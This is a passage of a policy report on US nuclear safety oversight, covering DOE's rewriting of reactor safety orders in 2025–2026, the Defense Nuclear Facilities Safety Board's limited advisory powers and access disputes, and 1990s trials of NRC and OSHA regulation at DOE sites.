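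### DOE's record since the 1990s

DOE can defend its record since then more easily. James Watkins, a retired admiral who became Secretary of Energy in 1989, admitted that production had come before safety and sent teams of inspectors to every major site. In 1996 DOE began requiring contractors to build safety checks into the planning of each job. DOE has finished cleaning up more than 90 of its 107 contaminated sites, including Fernald and Rocky Flats.

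Injury rates are low too. In the late 2010s, DOE's contractors had about one recordable injury or illness a year for every 100 full-time workers, compared with almost three in private industry. Average radiation doses are far below the legal limit. But these figures are little help in estimating the risk of a rare, serious accident, and they include many scientists who work in offices.

In 2008, GAO examined DOE's headquarters safety office against five standards for independent oversight and found that it fell short on all of them. The office had no role in reviewing the safety analyses of new high-hazard facilities and no staff of its own at the sites. It was unaware that 31 of DOE's 205 high-hazard facilities lacked a safety analysis that met rules issued in 2001. More than a third of the most common violations had not become less frequent over three years, despite the office's fines and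 notices. DOE had caused some of these problems by moving safety work from the independent office to the production programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider outside regulation if DOE did not fix them.

In 2014, a drum of waste burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the contents. Nobody had caught the mistake beforehand. Twenty-two workers received small doses of radiation, and the repository closed for almost three years. DOE's investigators blamed the department's own oversight as well as the contractors, and DOE cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee for the year by about 90%.

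### A deadline for new reactors

For decades DOE's system covered a shrinking weapons complex and a handful of research reactors, and there was little pressure to move quickly. This changed on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed the order *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). It directed the Secretary of Energy to approve at least three reactors under a new pilot programme, with the goal of all three reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary.

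Trump's order relied on a distinction Congress made in 1974, when it exempted the government's research reactors from NRC control but not reactors meant to prove a design's commercial value. It classed the new reactors as research, and so under DOE's authority, on the grounds that they would test "fundamental technological viability" and would not sell electricity. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, thinks this is legally dubious. His statement *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (Lyman, 2026) argues that the programme exists to get around the NRC's stricter licensing.

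That reading is plausible, since private companies were paying for the reactors and meant to sell later versions. DOE's authority does have limits. The law firm Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains that the department can authorise reactors built under contract for its own account, but not ones that supply a utility's customers.

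DOE briefed company executives in June 2025 at the headquarters of the industry's main lobby group. A DOE lawyer told them the department's job was to make sure the government was no longer a barrier, and another official promised a "streamlined set of requirements". In August DOE chose 11 projects by ten companies. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that research reactors typically take at least two years just to build.

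Safety staff based mostly at the Idaho laboratory rewrote the orders over the following months. The Idaho office was also running the pilot programme. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of the new orders, compared them with the old ones, and found that DOE had removed over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total.

| Subject | Earlier orders | Rewritten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Site security | Seven directives, over 500 pages in all | One order of 23 pages |
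| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order that keeps some of the manual |
| Radiation doses | Keep them as far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable | No such duty |
| Critical safety systems | An engineer responsible for each one | No such requirement |
| Protection of water supplies | Best available technology | No such requirement |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |

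Shorter rules are not necessarily less safe, and some specialists wanted changes. Many in the industry find the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable too burdensome, and Huff agrees it is worth reconsidering. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, said dropping it could save money by allowing thinner concrete shielding and longer shifts.

But short rules can also cause trouble for companies. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, said the old orders were so explicit that contractors had known how to comply with them. Campbell worried that a company might follow a looser DOE order on discharges and break the Clean Water Act, which still applied.

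The change in the sewer rule seems the hardest to defend, because the new wording weakens enforcement as well as the standard itself. An inspector can tell whether a company has broken a prohibition, but it is much harder to prove a violation when the company only "should" have avoided something.

The companies saw the new orders before the public knew they existed. DOE later called the early copies part of an "iterative effort", but the ones Brumfiel had seen were marked "Approved" on their covers, with nothing to indicate they were drafts. The orders became public in February 2026, a month after the NPR story. According to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), DOE announced their release in response to a freedom of information request. It maintained that the new orders kept up safety and security standards.

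DOE had to be more open when changing a regulation. In December 2025 the acting head of its safety office asked the acting under secretary to approve a permanent exception to parts of the worker safety regulation, 10 CFR 851, for contractors building advanced nuclear facilities. The Office of Nuclear Energy, which promotes the reactors, had applied for it on the contractors' behalf, according to the Department of Energy's *Approval of a permanent variance from certain requirements* (2025). In January, as the law required, DOE published a plan to drop some standards for that programme, including those on welding and breathing equipment. The orders on reactor security and groundwater dealt with much greater hazards, but DOE could change them in private because it had never put them into a regulation.

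### Who had to say yes

DOE also changed who approves the reactors. According to a DOE memo on the new process, an official in the Office of Nuclear Energy approves each safety analysis, and the Secretary of Energy personally approves the start-up of each new reactor. Companies negotiate the milestones for approval with DOE under a new technical standard, which DOE wrote to carry out the president's order.

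DOE also gives each company a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application. Trump's order required these teams to include people from any part of DOE with the power to "deconflict, oppose, or approve" the application, and told every member to report directly to the Secretary. As a result, people who might have objected to a reactor were put on a team assigned to move its application forward.

About 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed the 11 designs. Their work may well have been careful, but the Secretary, Chris Wright, was responsible for meeting the president's date and also had the final say on whether each reactor was ready. In January 2026, Wright also approved ending the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, which DOE had begun removing from its orders the previous August.

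The main weakness of rules that an agency can rewrite alone is that the agency can relax them when a deadline looks hard to meet, instead of changing the schedule or spending more. The president had set the schedule and the companies were paying for their own reactors, so the rules were the easiest of the three for DOE to change. DOE did not need permission from Congress, a court or another regulator to change its orders.

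The new framework has covered more than the pilot programme from the start. A Department of Energy policy applies it to all nuclear facilities that the Office of Nuclear Energy authorises on land the department owns or controls, and to some on military land. It therefore also covers later projects that do not have to meet the July date.

In February 2026, DOE removed another outside check on advanced reactors, environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Calvert Cliffs ruling against the AEC was based on the same Act. *DOE announces NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that DOE was creating a standing exclusion for these reactors, from site selection to decommissioning. DOE justified the exclusion by citing its own and other agencies' experience, current technology and accepted industry practice.

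### Four reactors by the fourth of July

The programme met its target. Four reactors had gone critical by the deadline, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026). Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was first, on 4 June. DOE announced Valar Atomics' Ward 250 on 18 June, Deployable Energy's Unity followed on 30 June, and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X started on the day of the deadline, 4 July. Ward 250 is in Utah and the other three are at the Idaho laboratory.

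DOE declared success on 1 July, after the third reactor, and *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reported the goal as met. But the executive order had asked for three reactors from the pilot programme, and one of the three DOE counted, Unity, came under a successor scheme called the Launch Pad (Department of Energy, 2026). The third pilot reactor was Aalo-X, so the programme met the letter of the order on the last possible day, with three of its 11 projects.

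Aalo's speed was still remarkable. It went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, according to the Department of Energy (2026). In *Red, white and glowing blue* (Brumfiel, 2026), Nick Touran, an engineer at a nuclear company outside the programme, was glad that companies were finally building small reactors after 40 years of talking about them. Supporters can fairly argue that the old system made it too hard to try anything new.

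The reactors had so far run only at very low power, though. Antares, Deployable and Aalo ran zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. These tests show that the physics of the core works, but they put little strain on the cooling system and create little of the highly radioactive material that makes a reactor accident dangerous. Valar's reactor was producing tens of kilowatts of heat by late June, about as much as a few domestic boilers. DOE expects reactors in the programme to start generating electricity in 2027.

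A successful start-up is weak evidence that DOE was right to cut the rules, because many of the deleted pages dealt with guards, waste, groundwater and workers' long-term exposure, where mistakes can take years to show. Fernald's neighbours learned of the uranium in their water three years after tests found it.

### How DOE's approvals reach the NRC

A company that wants to sell electricity from one of these designs still needs an NRC licence, so an outside regulator will eventually review it. The depth of that review is now in dispute. A second executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that DOE or the military had tested, and to focus on new risks rather than revisit those the other agency had already addressed.

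On 22 October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets an applicant cite a DOE or military authorisation as evidence that a reactor's safety features work. It had proposed the rule on 2 April. The reactor must have been tested and shown to function safely. The applicant must also explain how the earlier approval satisfies the NRC's regulations and address any differences in design, site or hazards.

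According to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule was "not a shortcut". He added that the NRC could be stricter than the other agencies about the consequences of severe accidents and natural disasters. Lyman told Reuters that the NRC's procedures, though flawed, were far more rigorous and transparent than those of DOE and the military, and urged the NRC to keep making its own judgements.

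The rule seems reasonable, because it would be wasteful to ignore data from a working reactor, but the quality of the DOE approval that comes with the data is a concern. The NRC has stated that it takes no part in DOE's decisions and can observe only selected parts of the process, and only when the company allows it. NRC staff will catch weaknesses in DOE's review if they examine a DOE authorisation as they would test data. But if they treat it as a finding they should not reopen, which is closer to what the president's order asked for, a risk that DOE missed under time pressure could pass straight into a commercial licence. Orrick also notes that companies will have a reason to avoid changing a design after DOE has approved it, because they would have to justify each important difference to the NRC.

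The president also put pressure on the NRC, despite its independence from DOE, including by demanding that it decide on new reactors within 18 months. But because the NRC was changing a regulation, it had to publish its proposal and wait for comments. It received 136 submissions and, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), responded by clarifying that applicants must still meet every legal requirement. Critics had more than six months to read and dispute the text before it took effect, whereas DOE's critics had to wait for a journalist to obtain its new orders, which DOE's reviewers were already using.

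### New directives for the laboratories

In August 2026 DOE also revised its rules for daily operations at its laboratories, plants and other sites. *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026) reports that DOE removed outdated and duplicated requirements after a review with laboratory leaders and technical experts. DOE said sites could work faster without weakening their safety and security protocols. It cited more than 30 years of recommendations from GAO, Congress and the National Academies.

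This argument has some merit. Outside reviewers have often complained that DOE micromanages its laboratories, and pointless paperwork takes up scientists' time without making anyone safer. The August changes may not have repeated the cuts to the reactor orders. But DOE again worked out the changes with the organisations that have to follow the rules, and it needed no outside approval.

The laboratories that follow these directives also host the Genesis Mission. The executive order that launched it gave DOE 270 days to demonstrate a first version of its AI platform. DOE could write a strict order on large training runs and put it into the laboratories' contracts, binding people who might otherwise have no specific rules to follow. But DOE could also remove it from the contracts if a launch date was at risk.

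## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an adviser without power to order

DOE's weapons sites have one permanent outside critic, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). Congress created this small federal agency in 1988 to examine safety at the sites and advise the Secretary of Energy. Its staff can inspect, investigate and publish their findings, but the Secretary decides what to do about them.

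### Why Congress chose an adviser

By 1988, the Chernobyl disaster and revelations about DOE's own sites had made Congress doubt that the department could run the weapons complex safely. Senator John Glenn of Ohio, where the Fernald plant was located, led the push for a new body. According to slides from DNFSB's *Community Outreach Event* (2025), Congress wanted experts who would give it unbiased and timely information.

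Congress could instead have put the sites under the NRC, or created a new regulator with similar powers. It seems to have decided against both mainly because it did not want an outsider to be able to stop nuclear weapons production. The law suggests this motive. A Secretary who concludes that a recommendation is unaffordable, or would interfere with production needed for the weapons stockpile, can set it aside and report the decision to the president and Congress.

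An expert board also suited a department whose own staff knew too little about the weapons reactors to question its contractors. Advisers could supply that knowledge while leaving DOE fully responsible for safety. The Board still defended this arrangement in 1998, when it argued against putting the sites under NRC regulation.

The Board covers only defence nuclear facilities. Its remit excludes, among other things, naval reactors, the transport of nuclear explosives and any facility that does no defence work, according to slides the Department of Energy (2026) prepared in April. The Board therefore doesn't cover most of what the science laboratories do, and probably doesn't cover the private reactors that DOE rushed to approve in 2026.

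### How the Board works

The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. The Board has a staff of about 130, according to SRS Watch, a group that campaigns on safety at Savannah River. Resident inspectors work full-time at the main sites, including Pantex in Texas, where contractors assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The inspectors write short weekly reports, which the Board has normally posted online. Other staff visit sites, study safety analyses and review the designs of new buildings while changes are still cheap.

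The Board can also require DOE to send it a report or give it a briefing by a certain date. This obliges the department to answer a question, but not to fix anything. For the most serious problems the Board makes a formal recommendation, which follows a procedure set by law:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft, and DOE has 30 days to comment.
2. The Board publishes the final recommendation and invites comments from the public.
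3. The Secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 with an extension, to accept or reject all or part of it.
4. If the Secretary rejects anything, the Board can repeat or revise its advice, and the Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision.
5. If the Secretary accepts, DOE has 90 days to write a plan and normally a year to carry it out. If it needs longer, it must explain why to Congress.

The procedure forces the Secretary to take a position in public, which makes a warning much harder to ignore than one in an internal memo. But the Secretary still makes the decision, unless the Board finds an imminent or severe danger, in which case the president decides.

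### From a recommendation to a contract clause

One of DOE's most important safety reforms began with the Board. By 1995 its members had concluded that DOE's safety requirements were too scattered and that sites applied them unevenly. That October they issued Recommendation 95-2, which asked DOE to build safety into work planning through a single system, with stricter controls for more dangerous jobs.

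DOE accepted the recommendation in January 1996 and produced its plan in April. In October it adopted the new approach, integrated safety management, as department-wide policy, and in June 1997 it added a standard clause to its contracts. Contractors now had to define the work, identify the hazards and put controls in place before starting a job, and learn from the results afterwards.

The process took 20 months. It worked because the Board supplied an idea that DOE was willing to adopt, and DOE had the power over contractors that the Board lacked. It is hard to say how many accidents the change prevented, since DOE was also closing many of its most dangerous plants in those years.

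### When DOE delays or refuses

As of AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an older profile of the agency, DOE had never formally rejected one of the Board's recommendations. But accepting a recommendation commits the department to little if it can then put off the work.

In 2012 the Board recommended that DOE clean up a contaminated building at Savannah River. A fire there could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above recommended annual limits, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety Board Slams Energy Department Plan to Weaken Oversight* (2018). Six years later DOE had still not dealt with the problem to the Board's satisfaction.

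DOE's response to Recommendation 2020-1 has been worse. The Board found that DOE's nuclear safety rules were too vague to ensure that sites protected workers and the public consistently. DOE agreed to a plan whose most important item was a new order on safety analyses. Experts from DOE, industry and the Board helped to draft the order, which was due on 27 December 2024. In May 2025 DOE wrote that, because of changes in the department, it could not estimate when it would finish the order or two related standards. The DNFSB (2026) reported this to Congress in January, and by July DOE had delivered none of the three documents. Over the same period, DOE rewrote its orders for the new private reactors within months.

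DOE also rejected Recommendation 2019-2 outright, and the Board had no way to appeal. The recommendation concerned the plant at Savannah River that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The Board feared that an accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could give large doses of radiation to people working nearby. DOE was still making some improvements to the plant's safety systems, but the Board could only require it to report on its progress. The Board began requiring annual reports in October 2023, and DOE did not submit the one due in April 2026.

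### The fight over access in 2018

The Board needs good information to give good advice, and DOE controls the sites, the documents and the people. The law requires the Secretary of Energy to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board considers necessary for its work. For most of the Board's history, DOE and its contractors provided this access without much argument.

On 14 May 2018 the Department of Energy (DOE) issued *DOE O 140.1, Interface with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, which restricted the Board's dealings with DOE sites. Its exclusions included facilities in Hazard Category 3 and below. An accident at one of these would mainly threaten people nearby, so the exclusion particularly weakened outside scrutiny of dangers to workers.

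At a public hearing that August, Board staff testified that they had had trouble getting information since May, including about a worker's complaint and the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. DOE officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety (Insurance Journal, 2018).

Congress sided with the Board in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2020, which let the Secretary refuse access only if a person lacked the right security clearance or did not need the access for their duties. DOE replaced its 2018 order in June 2020. GAO later found that some of the 2018 restrictions had no basis in law, according to HSToday's *DOE and Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Should Together Strengthen Oversight*.

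Even then, the two agencies needed a written agreement on how access would work. They signed it in February 2022, almost four years after the original order. The agreement seemed to work for a while. In July 2025, the DNFSB (2025) told Congress that DOE had not denied it any access in the previous six months.

### One member and no quorum

The Board needs three members for a quorum, and it fell to two on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, a radiation protection specialist whose term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

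The Board could still issue recommendations for a time, but in October 2025 Malone warned in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that it would lose that power by January unless the administration appointed new members. The White House did not restore the quorum. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* criticised the administration for still not nominating enough people. Without a quorum, the Board can't make formal recommendations, the only advice that the Secretary must publicly accept or reject.

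This happened without anyone abolishing the Board or changing the law. It is unclear whether anyone meant to weaken the Board, since President Biden also left seats empty. Summers was cautiously optimistic when he left. He said the Trump administration had "strongly supported" the Board's mission and that the White House budget office backed a funding increase of about 7%, according to Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog’s future*.

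The staff can do a good deal without a quorum. Before leaving, Summers gave senior officials the authority to require reports from DOE. In October 2025 the Board also sent DOE the results of an investigation at Pantex. It had opened the investigation after workers raised concerns about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during handling. Investigators identified 19 possible improvements.

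That autumn also showed how useful the Board can be. When Congress failed to pass a budget on time, DOE furloughed most of NNSA's federal staff, but the contractors continued nuclear operations. The DNFSB (2026) told the Secretary in April that its staff had kept monitoring them. The Board still had money when much of the government did not because Congress funds it in two-year cycles.

### What DOE withheld in 2026

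A project in Nevada had already shown how delay can make the Board's advice ineffective. NNSA is developing an underground laboratory there for subcritical experiments, which test plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Board staff were worried about a plan to exempt the project from DOE requirements on fire suppression and the safety of people underground. NNSA's own expert analysis had found that an exemption was not technically justifiable. NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption during the five months in 2025 when Board staff were trying to discuss the matter.

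In early 2026, NNSA began to cut off information that the Board had received for years. In July, Lee reported to Congress that the access problems were the worst in the Board's history. The DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months, including these:

| What Board staff wanted | NNSA's reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| To listen to a regular call on safety and operations at NNSA's sites | The call was only for NNSA staff and contractors |
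| Weekly highlights from Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee | They contained deliberative or "pre-decisional" information |
| To observe planning sessions on buildings and equipment, as they had for a decade | The sessions were pre-decisional and largely about facilities outside the Board's remit |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent safety exemptions at Pantex | The reviews were for internal purposes |
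| The schedule of subcritical experiments in Nevada | It went beyond the Board's mission |

The Pantex refusal is especially troubling because NNSA had exempted an area and a project there from parts of DOE's rules on safety analyses. Without the technical reviews, the Board could not properly judge whether NNSA had good reasons for the exemptions.

DOE left some other requests unanswered without formally refusing them. NNSA cut off access to databases at the Nevada site in February, and it released some of the site's reports and schedules only with parts blacked out. The Board also asked for the Secretary's memo on ending the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, and for a completed study of plutonium production. By July it had received neither.

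In at least one case, the lack of access stopped a safety review. Pantex uses electrical testers on nuclear explosives and their safety components, and a stray current could be very dangerous. Board staff had asked for 33 documents about the testers and held two meetings with NNSA and its contractors. On 11 March 2026, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the Board's legal authority. Almost four months later, NNSA had not answered.

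### DOE's reasons

The pause came a day after two senior DOE officials sent a memo to the department's field offices. They wrote that some offices had complained about Board staff asking for more than the law allowed. The memo told employees not to provide anything they thought might fall outside the Board's authority until headquarters and its lawyers had reviewed the request. It gave several reasons:

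- The Board is an adviser, and the Secretary must keep control of the sites.
- It may examine safety standards now in force, but not drafts.
- It has no authority over non-nuclear or non-defence facilities, or over the safety of the weapons themselves.
- DOE has to protect the confidential deliberations of the president and the Secretary.

DOE is right that the Board cannot give orders and has no authority to oversee weapon design. Some of the withheld reports probably did cover facilities outside its remit. But the DNFSB (2026), in an April letter to the Secretary, made a stronger case on most other points. The law lets the Board judge what information it needs. The clause that excludes weapons safety also guarantees the Board any information about weapons that it needs for its other work, and the memo omitted that guarantee.

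The argument about drafts is even weaker. When Congress amended the law after the 2018 dispute, it barred the Board from publishing DOE's deliberative material, a rule that would make little sense if the Board had no right to see that material. Withholding drafts from the Board also defeats much of the purpose of having an adviser, who can do the most good before a decision. A plan for an AI training run would also be pre-decisional until someone approved it.

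Some DOE officials also cited the Board's lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering. The Board replied that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. If the officials' view prevailed, a president could free the department from answering the Board by leaving the Board's seats empty.

### Publicity and technical standing

The Board can still embarrass DOE when the department ignores its advice, which is partly why its resident inspectors' reports matter. In 2026 the Board stopped posting them, along with its monthly site reports. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reports that the Board was working with DOE on a review of sensitive information. Weapons sites have real secrets, and the pause may be temporary, but the public lost a regular source of information about the sites just as DOE was raising production and loosening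 its rules.

DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026), one of the last monthly reports before the pause, records that staff met with the local DOE office's lawyer about the office's recent habit of denying them information. Anyone following the site could have learned about the dispute from this report two months before the Board's July report to Congress. Readers lost this kind of early notice when the monthly reports were paused.

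The Board also depends on its reputation for sound engineering, which it can maintain only if its staff keep up with what DOE is doing. DOE stopped using its established system for letting the Board and DOE's own safety experts comment on new directives. In March, the Board told the Secretary that it could not identify which safety standards to review that year, as noted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group in New Mexico.

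Money has been less of a problem so far, though the Board's budget is tiny compared with those of the DOE programmes it oversees. In July the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would authorise up to $45 million for the Board, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*. The same bill would authorise about $40 billion for NNSA and the defence clean-up, roughly 900 times as much.

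### What Congress can do

The Board must report to Congress twice a year on DOE's refusals, but the reports have little effect unless Congress acts on them. The Secretary missed a 30 May deadline to explain how DOE would resolve the dispute. In late November, Neugeboren was still reporting on the restrictions in Nevada (*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026).

On 20 November, some members of Congress asked DOE's inspector general to examine the August rewrite of the laboratories' operating directives, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They wanted to know how far contractors had influenced the changes and whether DOE had tested the changes' effect on safety. The inspector general can investigate but, like the Board, cannot restore the old rules.

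Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Congress has forced DOE to back down over access before, and it could tighten the law again or attach conditions to DOE's budget. Restoring the board's quorum would be harder, because the Senate can confirm new members only after the president nominates them.

### An adviser by the five tests

DOE writes the safety rules, and the Board can only comment on them. The Board has an unusually strong legal right of access to DOE's sites, documents, staff and meetings. But its staff need DOE's cooperation to use that right, and suing the Secretary would pit two parts of the executive branch against each other. The Board cannot stop dangerous work or punish anyone. For most of its history, it has been most effective at informing the public, which learned far more about the weapons sites from its reports than DOE had volunteered during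 the Cold War.

These strengths are valuable, and Recommendation 95-2 shows that an adviser can change a whole department when its leaders are willing to listen. But the Board loses influence just when DOE is under the most pressure to hurry, and DOE loses nothing if the Board stops working, because work at the weapons sites continues whether the Board has five members or one. Regulators that grant permission are in a different position. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, lacked a quorum for six months in 2017, it could not approve major new projects, so companies and the White House had a strong reason to want its seats filled.

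## Trials of outside regulation at government sites

DOE nearly got an outside regulator in the 1990s. Its leaders spent three years planning to transfer nuclear safety regulation to an outside body, and then, from late 1997 to early 1999, the NRC inspected three DOE facilities as if it already regulated them. This trial is the closest thing to an experiment on outside regulation of American government sites. Britain has gone further and licensed its nuclear weapons factories. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture inspects another agency's laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

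### From a bill to a pilot

In February 1994, four members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to make the NRC license all new DOE weapons and research facilities and to have a commission review the options for existing ones. John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, told a hearing in March that the NRC should regulate DOE's defence sites. John Conway, chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), opposed the idea, and DOE asked for time to study it. The bill never came to a vote, according to a DNFSB report to Congress (1998).

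Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, announced in 1993 that she wanted outside regulation of worker safety. In January 1995 she set up an advisory committee on nuclear safety, co-chaired by Ahearne. It reported that December, after eight two-day public meetings. GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) quotes the committee's conclusion that contamination at DOE's sites and the cost of cleaning it up were "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed".

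The committee recommended outside regulation of almost every aspect of safety, at weapons plants as well as laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, would regulate worker safety. DOE would keep control of the safety of nuclear explosives and, at first, of security. The members could not agree whether the NRC or a restructured DNFSB should regulate nuclear safety.

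A working group of federal officials, most of them from DOE, took up that question in 1996 and estimated the cost of two plans. One would have divided the job permanently between the NRC and the DNFSB, at $50 million to $60 million a year. The other would have given the NRC the whole job after ten years and merged the DNFSB into it, at $150 million to $200 million a year. O'Leary chose the second. Research facilities were to transfer within five years, clean-up sites before the end of ten, and weapons plants last (Stephens and Coleman, *Toward External Regulation of the Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities*). In December 1996 she announced that DOE would ask Congress for the necessary law, but she left office the next month and DOE never submitted a bill.

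O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, was more cautious. In June 1997 he and the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, agreed to run a two-year pilot first, at six to ten sites and excluding defence facilities. DOE officials told GAO that this was a more business-like way to reach the same goal. GAO disagreed, because the pilot's stated purpose was to help decide whether the NRC should regulate DOE at all, and O'Leary had already decided that it should.

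### How the NRC simulated regulation

L. Joseph Callan, who ran the NRC's staff, described the method to the commissioners in *Status Report of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Task Force on Oversight* (Callan, 1997). Inspectors would judge a site's practices against the standards the NRC thought right for the site's hazards. They would also work through a mock licence application to find out which rules fitted. They would tell DOE promptly about any serious danger, but they could not order anyone to fix it.

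The two agencies set eight objectives for the pilot. These included determining what each site would have to change, what regulation would cost both agencies, whether the NRC should license DOE or its contractors, and the "value added" by the NRC, a phrase the agencies later disagreed about.

The pilot began at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which the University of California runs for DOE. In December 1997 the NRC's team inspected every major facility it had identified there, including a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) and a laboratory that works with radioactive hydrogen. The team examined training, waste, radiation monitoring and emergency plans.

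The next site was the Radiochemical Engineering Development Center at Oak Ridge, where staff handle highly radioactive elements by remote control inside shielded rooms called hot cells. The third was a storage pool at Savannah River that held spent fuel from research reactors, some of it from abroad. DOE planned a fourth trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state but cancelled it.

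### What the inspectors found

The NRC's inspectors concluded that all three facilities were operating safely. They thought they could license Berkeley much as they licensed a large university, and GAO reported an estimate that this would take about a fifth of one employee's time each year.

The hot cells at Oak Ridge had no criticality alarms, which warn of an accidental chain reaction and which NRC rules normally required. The inspectors thought that the thick shielding and the limits on how much material each cell could hold made the risk low enough for an exemption. They also found a gap in the NRC's rules, which did not treat the heaviest elements as capable of a chain reaction because no NRC licensee had ever held enough of them.

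The most worrying finding came from Savannah River, where the storage pool would not have met the NRC's requirements for keeping track of nuclear material. *Status Report of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Task Force on Oversight* (Callan, 1998) reported apparent uncertainty about exactly what some of the stored fuel contained. Such uncertainty makes it harder to prevent theft or an accidental chain reaction, which was the worst accident that planners considered for the pool.

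OSHA ran its own trials at Berkeley and Oak Ridge, and its findings were less favorable than the NRC's. At Oak Ridge its inspectors recorded 75 violations, including 54 they classed as serious and two that needed immediate correction. They calculated that a private employer would have been fined $75,000 at Oak Ridge and $58,000 at Berkeley. Jones (1999), in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that OSHA would expect similar results at commercial sites of that size. By that comparison, DOE's laboratories were about as safe as ordinary workplaces, but they lacked an outside inspector who could make them correct violations.

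In July 1999 the NRC's new chairman, Greta Dicus, told Congress that DOE's requirements, "when adhered to", generally gave protection comparable to the NRC's (Dicus, 1999, *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*). That condition is important because NRC staff had found several apparent breaches of DOE's and the laboratory's own rules at a Brookhaven research reactor earlier that year. Their assessment, which was outside the pilot, found no significant safety problem.

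### The argument over cost

DOE estimated that bringing the three sites under the NRC would cost between $7 million and $23 million, and perhaps far more if the NRC applied its rules rigidly. The NRC thought this was much too high. GAO's staff reviewed the figures with the laboratory officials who had supplied the data, and Jones testified that DOE's estimates "appear inflated and misrepresent actual conditions".

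| What DOE counted | DOE's figure | What GAO and the NRC replied |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling two disused accelerators at Berkeley | Up to $75 million | The laboratory planned to do this anyway and now expected to pay about half as much |
| Criticality alarms at Oak Ridge | About $4 million | The NRC had told DOE it would probably waive the requirement |
| Dealing with inspections at the three sites | $2 million to $4 million a year | DOE could offset this by reducing its own oversight |

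The accelerator figure was the weakest. It came from a 1992 report, although the laboratory had given DOE newer data, and the NRC had no legal authority over accelerators at the time. In the transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999), Carl Paperiello, the senior NRC official who presented the pilot's results, asked how he could possibly require DOE to dismantle one.

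A more serious question was whether DOE would stop regulating a site once the NRC had started. DOE wanted to hold the Berkeley licence itself. NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan warned that if DOE's staff kept enforcing their own orders while the NRC checked the same work, the result would be "the worst of all worlds". Berkeley's radiation safety officer already took instructions from three parts of DOE.

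Four years later GAO asked DOE's field offices and contractors to estimate how their safety staffing would change under different regulatory arrangements at the ten science laboratories, which do little or no weapons work. *External Regulation Savings in Safety and Health Activities at DOE Science Laboratories* (2003) gives the results for DOE and its contractors. The last column below adds the extra $6.9 million a year that the NRC and OSHA together expected to need.

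| Arrangement | Change in yearly cost to DOE and contractors | Change including the regulators |
|---|---|---|
| DOE holds the licences and keeps its present style of oversight | $4.0 million to $5.2 million more | $10.9 million to $12.1 million more |
| Contractors hold the licences, with the same oversight | $0.6 million to $0.9 million less | $6.0 million to $6.3 million more |
| Contractors hold the licences and DOE relies on normal industry practice | $7.6 million to $9.5 million less | $0.7 million to $2.6 million less |
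| DOE copies the way NASA oversees its Jet Propulsion Laboratory | $41.2 million less | $34.3 million less |

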